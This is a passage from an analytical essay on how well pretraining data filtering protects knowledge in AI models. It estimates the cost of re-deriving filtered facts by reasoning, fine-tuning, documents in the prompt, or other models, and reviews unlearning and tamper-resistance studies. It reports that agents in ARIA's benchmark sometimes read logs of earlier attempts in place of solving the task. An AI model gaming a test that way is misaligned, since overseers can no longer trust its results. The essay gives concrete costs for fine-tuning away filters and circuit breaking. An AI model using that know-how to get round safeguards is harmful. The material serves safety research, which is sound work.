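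Rathi and Radford expect that capable models will have to reason at length about the filtered subject before answering, which would also make misuse of a served model easier to detect. They didn't measure the length of this reasoning.

### An experiment that would measure derivation cost

Measuring the effect would require training the same reasoning model twice, with and without the filter, and giving both versions the same problems at a range of inference budgets. The filtered subject should be harmless and its answers easy to check. A family of classic algorithms would do, because programs can be checked against test cases. Both versions need the same architecture, pretraining compute and later training in reasoning, and the filter has to cover the data for that later training too.

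An experimenter can easily allow a model more attempts, but can't set the length of its reasoning just by asking it to think for 4,000 tokens, because models largely ignore such instructions unless they have been trained on them. *Budget Internalization* (2026) uses a more reliable method, cutting off the reasoning at the limit and making the model answer from what it has written so far. Its experiments also show why the filtered and unfiltered models need identical reasoning training. A model trained to solve problems within 4,000 tokens did better near that budget, but when it could use 64,000 tokens it scored 9.1 percentage points below the original model on a test of difficult science questions. If only one of the two models had such training, its results would level off for reasons unrelated to the filter. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) makes the more general point that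 a comparison of two models at one budget may not hold at another.

The experiment would produce a curve of success against inference budget for each version of the model. Suppose the unfiltered version solves half the problems with 1,000 tokens each and the filtered version needs 200,000. The filter then multiplies the inference needed by 200, and the token counts can be converted into money at the current price per token. If the filtered version never solves half the problems, however many tokens it uses, inference alone isn't enough to reach that success rate. The experimenter would also have to count the wrong answers, to include the work of checking them.

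A filtered model that succeeds after many attempts may have recalled the answer rather than derived it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) asked models trivia questions up to 256 times each and found that repeated sampling brings up facts that a model has stored but rarely produces. If the filter missed a few documents, repeated sampling could bring up facts from them in the same way. One control would be to plant some invented prices in the original corpus, where nothing else implies them, and let the filter remove them. If the filtered model gets those prices right more often than chance, the filter missed some of them.

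Ideally the experimenter would repeat all this at several model sizes to find out whether the gap in inference shrinks with scale or grows, as the compute slowdown does. That would be expensive. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for even the multiple-choice exams to be informative, and a model that reasons well has to be much larger.

### The closest work so far

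Nobody has yet published an experiment that filters knowledge out of the training text and then tests whether the model can work it out by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had models reason their way back to missing algorithms, but they removed the algorithms after training, and a model may keep traces of what it once learned. In chess experiments by Marosi and Antal, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

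Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came closer with pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained only on text published before 1931 and the other on the modern web. The researchers showed both models example Python code and counted how many programming problems each solved at least once in 100 attempts. The models trained on old text did far worse, but they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

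But the two models differ in much more than one subject. The old text lacks nearly a century of science, and much of it comes from poor scans, which make it harder to learn from. Some modern text also got in, and the largest model has learned about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also plotted success against training compute, always with 100 attempts, so their results don't show how much extra inference would make up for the missing text.

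*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer also gave it some training in reasoning by having it explain observations that 19th-century physics can't account for, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on a physics test, but the developer picked the version that scored highest on that test, which inflates the result. The model card also has no comparison with a matching model trained on modern text.

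The easiest comparison to run would use the largest pair of models from the talkie project. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers both for download so that others can run controlled comparisons, and anyone could plot their success on the programming problems against the number of attempts. But both are base models, which have not been trained to reason before answering, so the plot would show what a model can achieve by guessing more often, and perhaps very little about what it could achieve by thinking for longer.

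## What it costs to reason out a missing piece of knowledge

Nobody has measured what it costs to derive a fact with a properly filtered model, but it is fairly easy to see what the cost consists of. Someone who wants the fact pays for an attempt, pays to find out whether the answer is right, and starts again if it isn't. Four quantities determine the total:

- *c*, the inference cost of one attempt
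- *v*, the cost of checking one candidate answer
- *p*, the success rate, meaning the chance that one attempt gives a right answer
- *F*, the fixed cost of getting started, such as hardware and the time it takes to learn enough about the subject to pose the problem

### The expected cost

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*. To see why, call that number *N*. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves the person where they started, with another *N* attempts to go on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. Someone waiting for a six on a fair die needs six rolls on average. Since each attempt costs *c* + *v*, the expected derivation cost is

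*F* + (*c* + *v*)/*p*

Suppose an attempt costs $100 in inference, checking an answer costs $1,000, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and there are no fixed costs. The derivation then takes 100 attempts on average at $1,100 each, or $110,000. If checking were free, it would cost $10,000. Halving the price of inference saves $5,000, while halving the cost of checking saves $50,000. Doubling the success rate saves $55,000, because it halves the average number of attempts.

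A filter works mainly by lowering *p*. If the same model would answer correctly half the time without the filter, the fact would cost $2,200, so the filter makes it 50 times more expensive. Fixed costs reduce this ratio. Someone who must first spend $50,000 on hardware and study would pay $52,200 without the filter and $160,000 with it, only about three times as much.

The cost also varies widely around the average. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, 69 attempts give a 50% chance, 100 give 63% and 230 give 90%. So half of the people who keep trying until they succeed would pay about $76,000 or less, and one in ten would pay more than $253,000. Someone with only $22,000, a fifth of the expected cost, can afford 20 attempts and has an 18% chance of success. A derivation cost well above a person's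 budget therefore makes success less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they rarely are, because every attempt comes from the same weights. If the model misunderstands something the answer depends on, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt.

A model with a 1% chance of success on its first attempt could be in either of two situations. In the first, every later attempt also has a 1% chance. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the model can find the answer, in which case each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that it never will. After 100 attempts, the chance of success is 63% in the first situation and 10% in the second, where further attempts add almost nothing. The expected cost of trying until success is infinite in the second situation, because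 there is a 90% chance that no attempt will ever succeed.

In practice they would give up. After 20 failures in the second situation, the chance that the model can find the answer at all has dropped from 10% to a little over 1%, and a sensible person would try a different model or approach. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so people have to estimate it from their failures, and they may quit just before they would have succeeded or waste a lot of money on a problem the model can't solve.

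*p* is almost never exactly zero. A language model gives nearly every next token some probability, so any answer would turn up eventually. But if the answer takes 200 tokens and the model gives each a 1% chance, its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and no budget would cover enough attempts to find it. A model that lacks an essential idea may be in roughly this position.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that some discoveries are out of reach for language models. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction draws conclusions from given rules, induction generalises from many observations, and abduction comes up with a new explanation. When Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, there were too few relevant observations to generalise from. Nobody could have deduced the theory's starting assumptions, since deductions begin from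 them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the rest of the work if given Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally incapable of coming up with them.

Even if this is right about general relativity, most of what a filter removes probably takes a smaller conceptual leap to derive. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this genuine conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. A model that can do this could presumably reconstruct many removed techniques from the papers the filter left in place.

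### Twenty algorithms to reinvent

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how *p* behaves when a model has lost a piece of knowledge. For each of 20 classic algorithms, they wanted a model that didn't know it. Training a new model without the algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress something a finished model knows. They asked the model questions about the algorithm, had another model grade the answers, and rewarded only answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. In later tests, between 90% and 96% of the answers, depending on the model, met the second condition.

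They then gave the model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with the missing algorithm or something equivalent. For Dijkstra's algorithm, they asked it to invent a way to find the shortest routes through a network of *N* points in a number of steps that grows no faster than *N*². The model could run code while it worked. When it submitted a program, a computer checked whether the program gave the right outputs within a time limit. If it didn't, a verifier (by default another copy of the same model) tried to diagnose the mistake, and the model could submit again, for up to 20 rounds. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each combination of algorithm, model and hint level. The three levels were no hint, a high-level hint about the general approach, and a step-by-step description in words.

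The three models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, succeeded on average in 30.1% of trials without hints, 38.8% with high-level hints and 72.5% with step-by-step hints. Before unlearning, it had succeeded in 80.7% without hints. Gemma-4-12B, also a reasoning model, did slightly better than Qwen3-4B-Thinking after unlearning (35.2%, 40.5% and 73.2%). Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is the same size as Qwen3-4B-Thinking but doesn't reason at length, succeeded in 6.6%, 13.3% and 46.6%.

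Comparing the two Qwen models suggests how much reasoning matters once a model can no longer recall the knowledge. Before unlearning, the reasoning model succeeded about twice as often as the other model. After unlearning, it succeeded between four and five times as often. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with the concern that better reasoning makes filtering less protective.

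The averages conceal large differences between algorithms. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the success rate without hints converted into the expected number of trials:

| Algorithm | Before unlearning | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint | Expected trials, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list) | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 1.0 |
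| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 100.0% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest routes when some steps have negative length) | 86.7% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 4.4 |
| Prim (cheapest way to connect every point) | 99.2% | 0% | 10.2% | 100.0% | unknown |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 100.0% | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% | unknown |
| Pollard's rho (finding a factor of a number) | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 75.0% | unknown |

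After unlearning, the model found ten of the 20 algorithms in about two trials each on average, compared with about one before, and never found the other ten. The average success rate of 30.1% would correspond to a little over three trials per algorithm, which isn't typical of either group. Losing an algorithm either raised the number of trials very little or raised it by more than the experiment could measure, with hardly anything in between. If filtered subjects behave like this, a developer can't sensibly describe a filter's effect with a single multiple, because the multiple would be small for some facts and unknown for the rest.

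Without hints, there were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with difficulty ratings from a competitive programming website. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low ratings, and none recovered any of the six with higher ratings.

The exception among the easy ones is the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it doesn't, and whenever the counter is at zero it takes the next item as the new candidate. Each subtraction cancels two different items, and the majority item is too common to be cancelled out completely, so it is the candidate left at the end. The models could write the few lines of code from a step-by-step description, but the algorithm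 was hard for them to think of. Gemma-4-12B never succeeded without a hint, and it succeeded 3.1% of the time with the high-level hint and 87.5% with the step-by-step description.

### What 128 failures show

Zero successes in 128 trials show only that an algorithm's true success rate is probably below about 2%, since a rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes 5% of the time. At a true rate of one in a thousand, a model would have an 88% chance of failing all 128 trials, so the experiment can't distinguish an algorithm that takes a thousand trials on average to find from one the model would never find.

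If a trial on a programming problem costs ten cents and a computer can check the result for almost nothing, a success rate of one in a thousand means that deriving the answer costs about $100. At the same success rate, the $1,100 attempts in the earlier example would bring the cost to $1.1 million.

A model in this experiment could submit up to 20 programs per trial and received a verdict on each, so the 4.4 trials for Bellman–Ford may include anywhere from four or five programs to several dozen. People who can't test their answers as easily would probably need more attempts.

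Zhao and colleagues also found that the number of recovered algorithms levelled off quickly as they allowed more rounds of revision, typically within two to five. In the largest runs with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, every algorithm the model ever recovered had already appeared in the first round of some trial. Running more trials seemed a more promising way to recover new algorithms than revising the same program for longer, although the gains from more trials diminished too. They think this is because a trial's success depends largely on the approach the model starts with. A new trial may start with a different approach, whereas revision tends to improve the one already chosen.

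### Having the idea and carrying it out

The success rate *p* is the chance that the model hits on the right idea multiplied by the chance that it then turns that idea into a working answer. If the first is 5% and the second is 60%, *p* is 3%. Most of the other findings concern one of these two factors.

The verifier mainly improved the average success rate. Without feedback, the models wrote less and less in later rounds, stopped exploring, and sometimes abandoned the problem or attributed their failures to the testing software, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate was 20.5% without a verifier, 30.1% when it verified its own work, and 36.6% when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did. But it recovered exactly half of the algorithms in all three cases, so better feedback made it more reliable on problems it could already solve without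 helping it solve the others.

Hints supply part or all of the missing idea. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms without hints, 13 with high-level hints, and all 20 at least occasionally with step-by-step hints. Getting step-by-step hints is very close to looking the answer up, so their success isn't surprising, although the model still recovered Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that crosses every link in a network exactly once, in only 4.7% of trials. High-level hints are more relevant to filtering because a passing remark in an unfiltered document may reveal about as much. For Prim's algorithm, a high-level hint raised the model's success rate from zero to about one in ten.

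In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues prevented four reasoning models, including two larger ones of 27 and 31 billion parameters, from writing the names of algorithms, without removing any of the models' knowledge. Success rates fell by 23.2 percentage points on average. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had solved the Stoer–Wagner problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that can be cut to split a network in two, in 69.5% of trials. It failed every time when it couldn't write the name. In one of those trials, it submitted a program that looked only for the single point whose links had the smallest total weight.

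Much of what looks like problem-solving is therefore the model recognising a problem, naming the standard method and recalling how it works. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by rewriting famous research results as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. The test with names also gives reason not to draw conclusions from small models. The two larger models solved each of the 20 problems in at least some trials without writing any names, including Stoer–Wagner in 31.2% and 68.8% of trials. They still had the algorithms in their weights and may have been better at recalling them in some other way, but a filter that leaves traces would have the same problem.

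### How far the algorithm results carry over to filtering

Using unlearning in place of filtering could bias the results in either direction. The models may have kept some of what they were supposed to forget. After unlearning, over a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to questions about Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed some knowledge of it, so some of the model's 55.5% success on that problem may be recall. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as approximate upper limits on what a model could reinvent.

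That may overstate how well the method works. The grader penalised any answer that correctly described the algorithm's central mechanism, even if the answer presented it as newly derived. Unlearning may therefore have taught the models to avoid the idea they later had to find, which a filter wouldn't do. Although the training questions were about concepts and not the programming problems, and the models could implement the algorithms once they had hints, this shows only that they could still use the idea when given it.

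Unlearning sometimes damaged general reasoning as well. Gemma-4-12B scored 82.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems before unlearning how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression, and 45.6% afterwards. Its failure to reinvent that algorithm may therefore be weak evidence of how hard the algorithm is. But Gemma solved Dijkstra's problem in 52.3% of trials before unlearning and 88.3% afterwards, which can't be an effect of knowing less. Zhao and colleagues unlearned each algorithm only once per model, so it is unclear how much of this is chance.

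The models are also small, and much less capable than those people use for difficult work in late 2026. The experiment gives no reason to think that the stronger models would fail on the nine unrecovered algorithms. The problem statements also helped, since they made clear that a method existed and how fast it had to be. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment similarly knew that there was a design to find. Someone working with a filtered model may not know enough to ask such a precise question.

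### Checking the answers

Checking is easiest in mathematics. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone has to make sure that the program states the right theorem, but doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is. *v* is then close to zero, and a model can fail thousands of times with no expense beyond inference.

Programs are slightly harder to check, because a wrong program can pass every test. For the majority vote problem, Gemma-4-12B submitted a program that looked at 64 places in the list, chosen by a fixed formula, and counted how often the items there occurred. It passed every test, because in an ordinary list at least one of 64 samples will almost certainly hit the majority item. But since the formula never changes, there are lists on which all 64 samples miss. Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program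 and threw out the false successes, so checking took an expert's time even in an experiment with automatic tests.

Physical checking is much slower. If a filter has removed all the recipes for a certain blue pottery glaze and a model proposes candidates, somebody has to mix each glaze, put it on a pot and fire it, which takes perhaps two days. At a success rate of 1%, a potter with one kiln would need 200 days on average. More kilns would shorten the wait but raise the fixed cost. Faster or cheaper inference would make almost no difference.

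The potter also has to interpret the failures. A pot may come out brown because the recipe is wrong or because the kiln was too cool, and a beginner who can't tell which will sometimes throw away a correct recipe. If the beginner throws away correct recipes half the time, the effective success rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the expected cost doubles. An experienced potter might notice that the surface is right and only the colour is off, and ask the model to change just one ingredient. The next attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last, so the attempts are no longer independent, this time to the potter's advantage.

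Even experts can take a long time to understand a failure. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists believed carried light, and found no sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, concluded that the ether's effects must somehow be hidden. Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether get shorter in the direction of travel, by just enough to cancel the expected signal. The measurement was sound, but the right interpretation came only 18 years later, when Einstein offered a theory that did without the ether.

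Expertise can also save money by reducing the number of full checks. In the earlier example, each attempt costs $100, each check costs $1,000, and one answer in 100 is right. If someone could look over each answer for $10 and discard nine out of ten wrong ones without losing any right ones, 1,000 attempts would leave 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones to check in full. The attempts and inspections would cost $110,000 and the 109 full checks $109,000, or $21,900 for each success instead of $110,000. Another model could do the inspecting if it were good enough, but if it learned from the same filtered text, it may well accept the same plausible mistakes.

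A filter hinders beginners far more than specialists, and this difference probably accounts for much of its practical effect. A specialist can pose the problem well, check answers easily and learn from failures, and is also less likely to need the model in the first place. A beginner would gain the most from an unfiltered model, but with a filtered one has the lowest success rate and the most difficulty checking answers.

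### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Models trained only on old text, such as talkie, offer another way to study derivation. The text predates later discoveries, so no one has to filter them out, and researchers know which discoveries to test for.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known version of this test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. He considers this a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a variant with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports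 that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, so Hassabis presumably expects some system to be able to pass by then.

The attempts so far are a long way from passing. 张 describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905. But it didn't build on the suggestion, and it mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but showed little sign of understanding.

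Hla knew what to look for, so that one remark is weak evidence of a low but positive success rate. A physicist in 1899 who read through thousands of the model's answers would have had no particular reason to pick out the one about pulses. If a right answer is rare and looks no better than the wrong ones, recognising it may take far more effort than producing it.

Part of these models' weakness comes from poor scans rather than missing discoveries. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same compute, models trained on pre-1931 text from ordinary scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Newer software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts that the training data is meant to exclude.

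The other persistent problem is that text from later years leaks into the training data. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, which can come from misdated files or modern introductions to old books, but it missed some. They also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

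*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more direct check for leaks, using questions about 2,344 historical events. A right answer about an event after the cutoff shows that something leaked. The check works only if the model can also answer questions about events before the cutoff, since a model that knows little history will appear free of leaks. Similarly, a low score on the forget domain is weak evidence that a filter worked unless the model does well on comparable questions outside that domain.

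Researchers can test models on material published after their training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 30 scientific papers, some published before a model's cutoff and some after. The agents did worse on the newer papers, which suggests that they had relied on memory for the older ones. However, publication dates are only a rough guide to what a model has seen, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates.

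Researchers can also invent the laws that a model has to discover, so that no text contains them. 张 reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on many imaginary planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity, to see whether it would find the law. It came up with a different wrong law for each system. The model could evidently fit the data without finding the one rule behind it, so it would have misled a person who relied on it for a new planetary system.

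ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, put agents into simulated worlds whose hidden rules they had to work out by running experiments. In one of its two benchmarks, it made 50 attempts with each model and configuration to see how much the results varied and how the agents failed. This is the kind of data needed to estimate *p*. In the other, it ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, which makes a model look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three. ARIA also found that when agents could see old logs or shared folders, they sometimes tried to read about earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

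Hassabis's test, as he describes it, sets no limit on effort, so even a pass would not show how much effort the derivation takes. A system might reach general relativity in its first answer or in its millionth. Graders today would recognise the theory at once, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to compare each candidate with nature. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and the physicist could have checked that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists had to wait until the eclipse of 1919 to check the bending of starlight by the Sun. Someone with a filtered model is in the position of the 1911 physicist, and can check an answer easily only if the missing fact explains something they can already observe.

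## Cheaper ways to fill the gap than reasoning

The knowledge that a filter removes from a model's training data still exists in papers, in datasets and usually in other models. Getting it from one of those may take far less effort than having the filtered model work it out by reasoning. A physicist who wanted general relativity in 1911 had to derive it because nobody had written it down yet, but a person with a filtered model is rarely in that position.

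So a filter can't protect a piece of knowledge beyond the cost of the cheapest route to it. Let *C* be the derivation cost, which covers all the attempts and checks at a given success rate plus any fixed costs. Let *T* be the cost of fine-tuning the model on relevant data, *S* the cost of finding documents and putting them in the prompt, and *M* the cost of using a different model that has the knowledge. The level of protection is then

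min(*C*, *T*, *S*, *M*)

Suppose a potter wants a blue glaze recipe that a filter has removed from a model's training data. Each attempt to derive it costs $100 in inference, and each trial firing costs $1,000. The filtered model gets the recipe right one time in 100, so *C* is $110,000. Tracking down an old trade manual costs $300 and one firing confirms its recipe, so *S* is $1,300. A rival company's unfiltered model is right half the time, so *M* is $2,200. Gathering enough glaze recipes to fine-tune the filtered model costs $20,000, after which it does as well as the rival's model, so *T* is $22,200.

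The level of protection here is $1,300, and a better filter that doubled *C* to $220,000 would not change that. If every copy of the manual disappeared, the level of protection would rise to $2,200. If the rival company also removed the recipe, it would rise to $22,200. The potter would face the full $110,000 only if nobody could get the training data either.

The easiest route depends on the person, since a beginner may not know that the manual exists. People can also combine routes. A document that only hints at the answer can make a derivation more likely to succeed, as the hints did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

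### Fine-tuning on relevant data

Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard built into a model. The main evidence that filtering provides it comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without their filter. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which Chen and colleagues also used. The questions needed cleaning up first, because a program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored at about chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, where educated guessing is easier.

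The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. It did about as well as filtering at first, but it quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models gained no hazardous biology knowledge from the same fine-tuning, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

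A filter that withstands ten times more fine-tuning than a weak safeguard can still offer very little resistance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, because anyone who can run a hundred steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so one run takes close to ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate may be a little low, since the filtered models hadn't fully caught up when the longest run ended, but several times as much would still be trivial compared with the cost of training the model.

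The estimate assumes the person already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real bottleneck. The datasets and test questions in WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of an expert's time. WMDP is also a fairly harmless proxy, and text on the truly hazardous subject might be harder to assemble. But part of the $200,000 paid for test questions, which someone who only wanted to fine-tune a model wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects fine-tuning results.

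Researchers also dispute whether the filter caused the resistance at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing how an unfiltered model's weights are expressed reproduces, with little effort, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues observed. If this is right, the resistance over 10,000 steps may have had little to do with the missing knowledge.

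### How the cost of fine-tuning changes with size

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Companies and universities usually release such models with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models.

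They then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins and measured how much computation each needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the dollar figures are based on the study's price of $4 per hour for one chip.

| Parameters | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
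|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover from filtering than smaller ones. They had expected the reverse, since larger models learn more from each token. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. Marosi and Antal found the opposite trend with chess and programming languages, so it isn't clear which trend applies to large language models.

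The largest models in the table are small compared with the leading open-weight language models. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), about a thousand times as many as the largest protein model. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, undoing a filter on a model that large would take roughly $50,000 to $80,000 in computing. This estimate is very crude because it extrapolates from proteins to text and far beyond the range of the data. But Maiwald and colleagues also think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

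Their figures leave out the cost of finding the data, but this makes little difference for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. They also found that data the filter had allowed could close part of the gap. In one test, the models predicted how changes to a viral protein affect it. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone took the filtered 3-billion-parameter model 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of measurements, the figure was 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect, but someone who couldn't get the removed data could have undone part of it.

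### Making fine-tuning more expensive

Developers can also try to raise *T* deliberately. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They first removed the most strongly medical documents from the training text, which made up 20% of all tokens. Then, once every 50 training steps, they showed the model a batch of the removed text and adjusted its weights in the opposite direction from usual, so that it became worse at predicting medical text. They measured the effect by counting how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

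At 113 million parameters, a model with document filtering alone needed 0.13 million tokens, and one with added suppression needed 0.39 million, three times as many. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million, one with token filtering needed 0.23 million, and one with document filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. Suppression hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, although it made their predictions somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

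Both token counts are small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. One hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, and 2.09 million tokens is about 20 novels, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed, the twentyfold increase raises the computing bill from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents. Fine-tuning eventually overcame every method Glarou and Jaggi tested, and they present their result as evidence that more fine-tuning is necessary, not that fine-tuning fails.

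These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions as fine-tuning continued. The suppressed models scored lower than the document-filtered models throughout, but by the end they did no worse than the token-filtered ones. The factor of 20 therefore applies to one measure of medical knowledge and may be much smaller on others. The result is still encouraging because the factor grew with every increase in model size, but nobody knows whether that would continue in models large enough to be dangerous.

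### Supplying the documents

Most people wouldn't need to fine-tune anything, because a model can use a document in its prompt without further training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, as did the unfiltered one.

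Circuit breaking did help here, since models trained with it failed to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. A developer could therefore combine the two methods, using filtering to defend against fine-tuning and circuit breaking to defend against documents in the prompt. But none of the tested combinations withstood fine-tuning and documents in the prompt together.

For a person who already has the right paper, *S* is close to zero, since a model can read a long paper for a few cents or less. Much of the checking is also already done, because somebody ran the experiments and reported what worked. The reader may therefore need only one trial firing instead of the hundred that a derivation would need.

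In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues didn't worry much about this, because a person who can connect a model to a search tool can also use that tool directly. On this view, the model offers little uplift (help beyond what the person could get by other means), and a filter succeeds if it removes what the model could add from its own knowledge.

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had given up this argument, because he gets enormous help from AI even with programming, which he can do himself. The argument failed because finding a text is often the easy part. Suppose the potter's search turns up a 60-page chemistry thesis on copper glazes, written in Czech. A beginner can't read it, can't adjust its quantities for her own materials and kiln, and won't know why her first pot came out brown. A capable model can help with all of this, even if it had read nothing about glazes before she pasted in the thesis. The argument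 still holds for a single fact that a search engine returns whole, such as the melting point of tin, because the model adds almost nothing. It's weakest for long technical procedures, which are presumably what developers worry about most.

### Using another model

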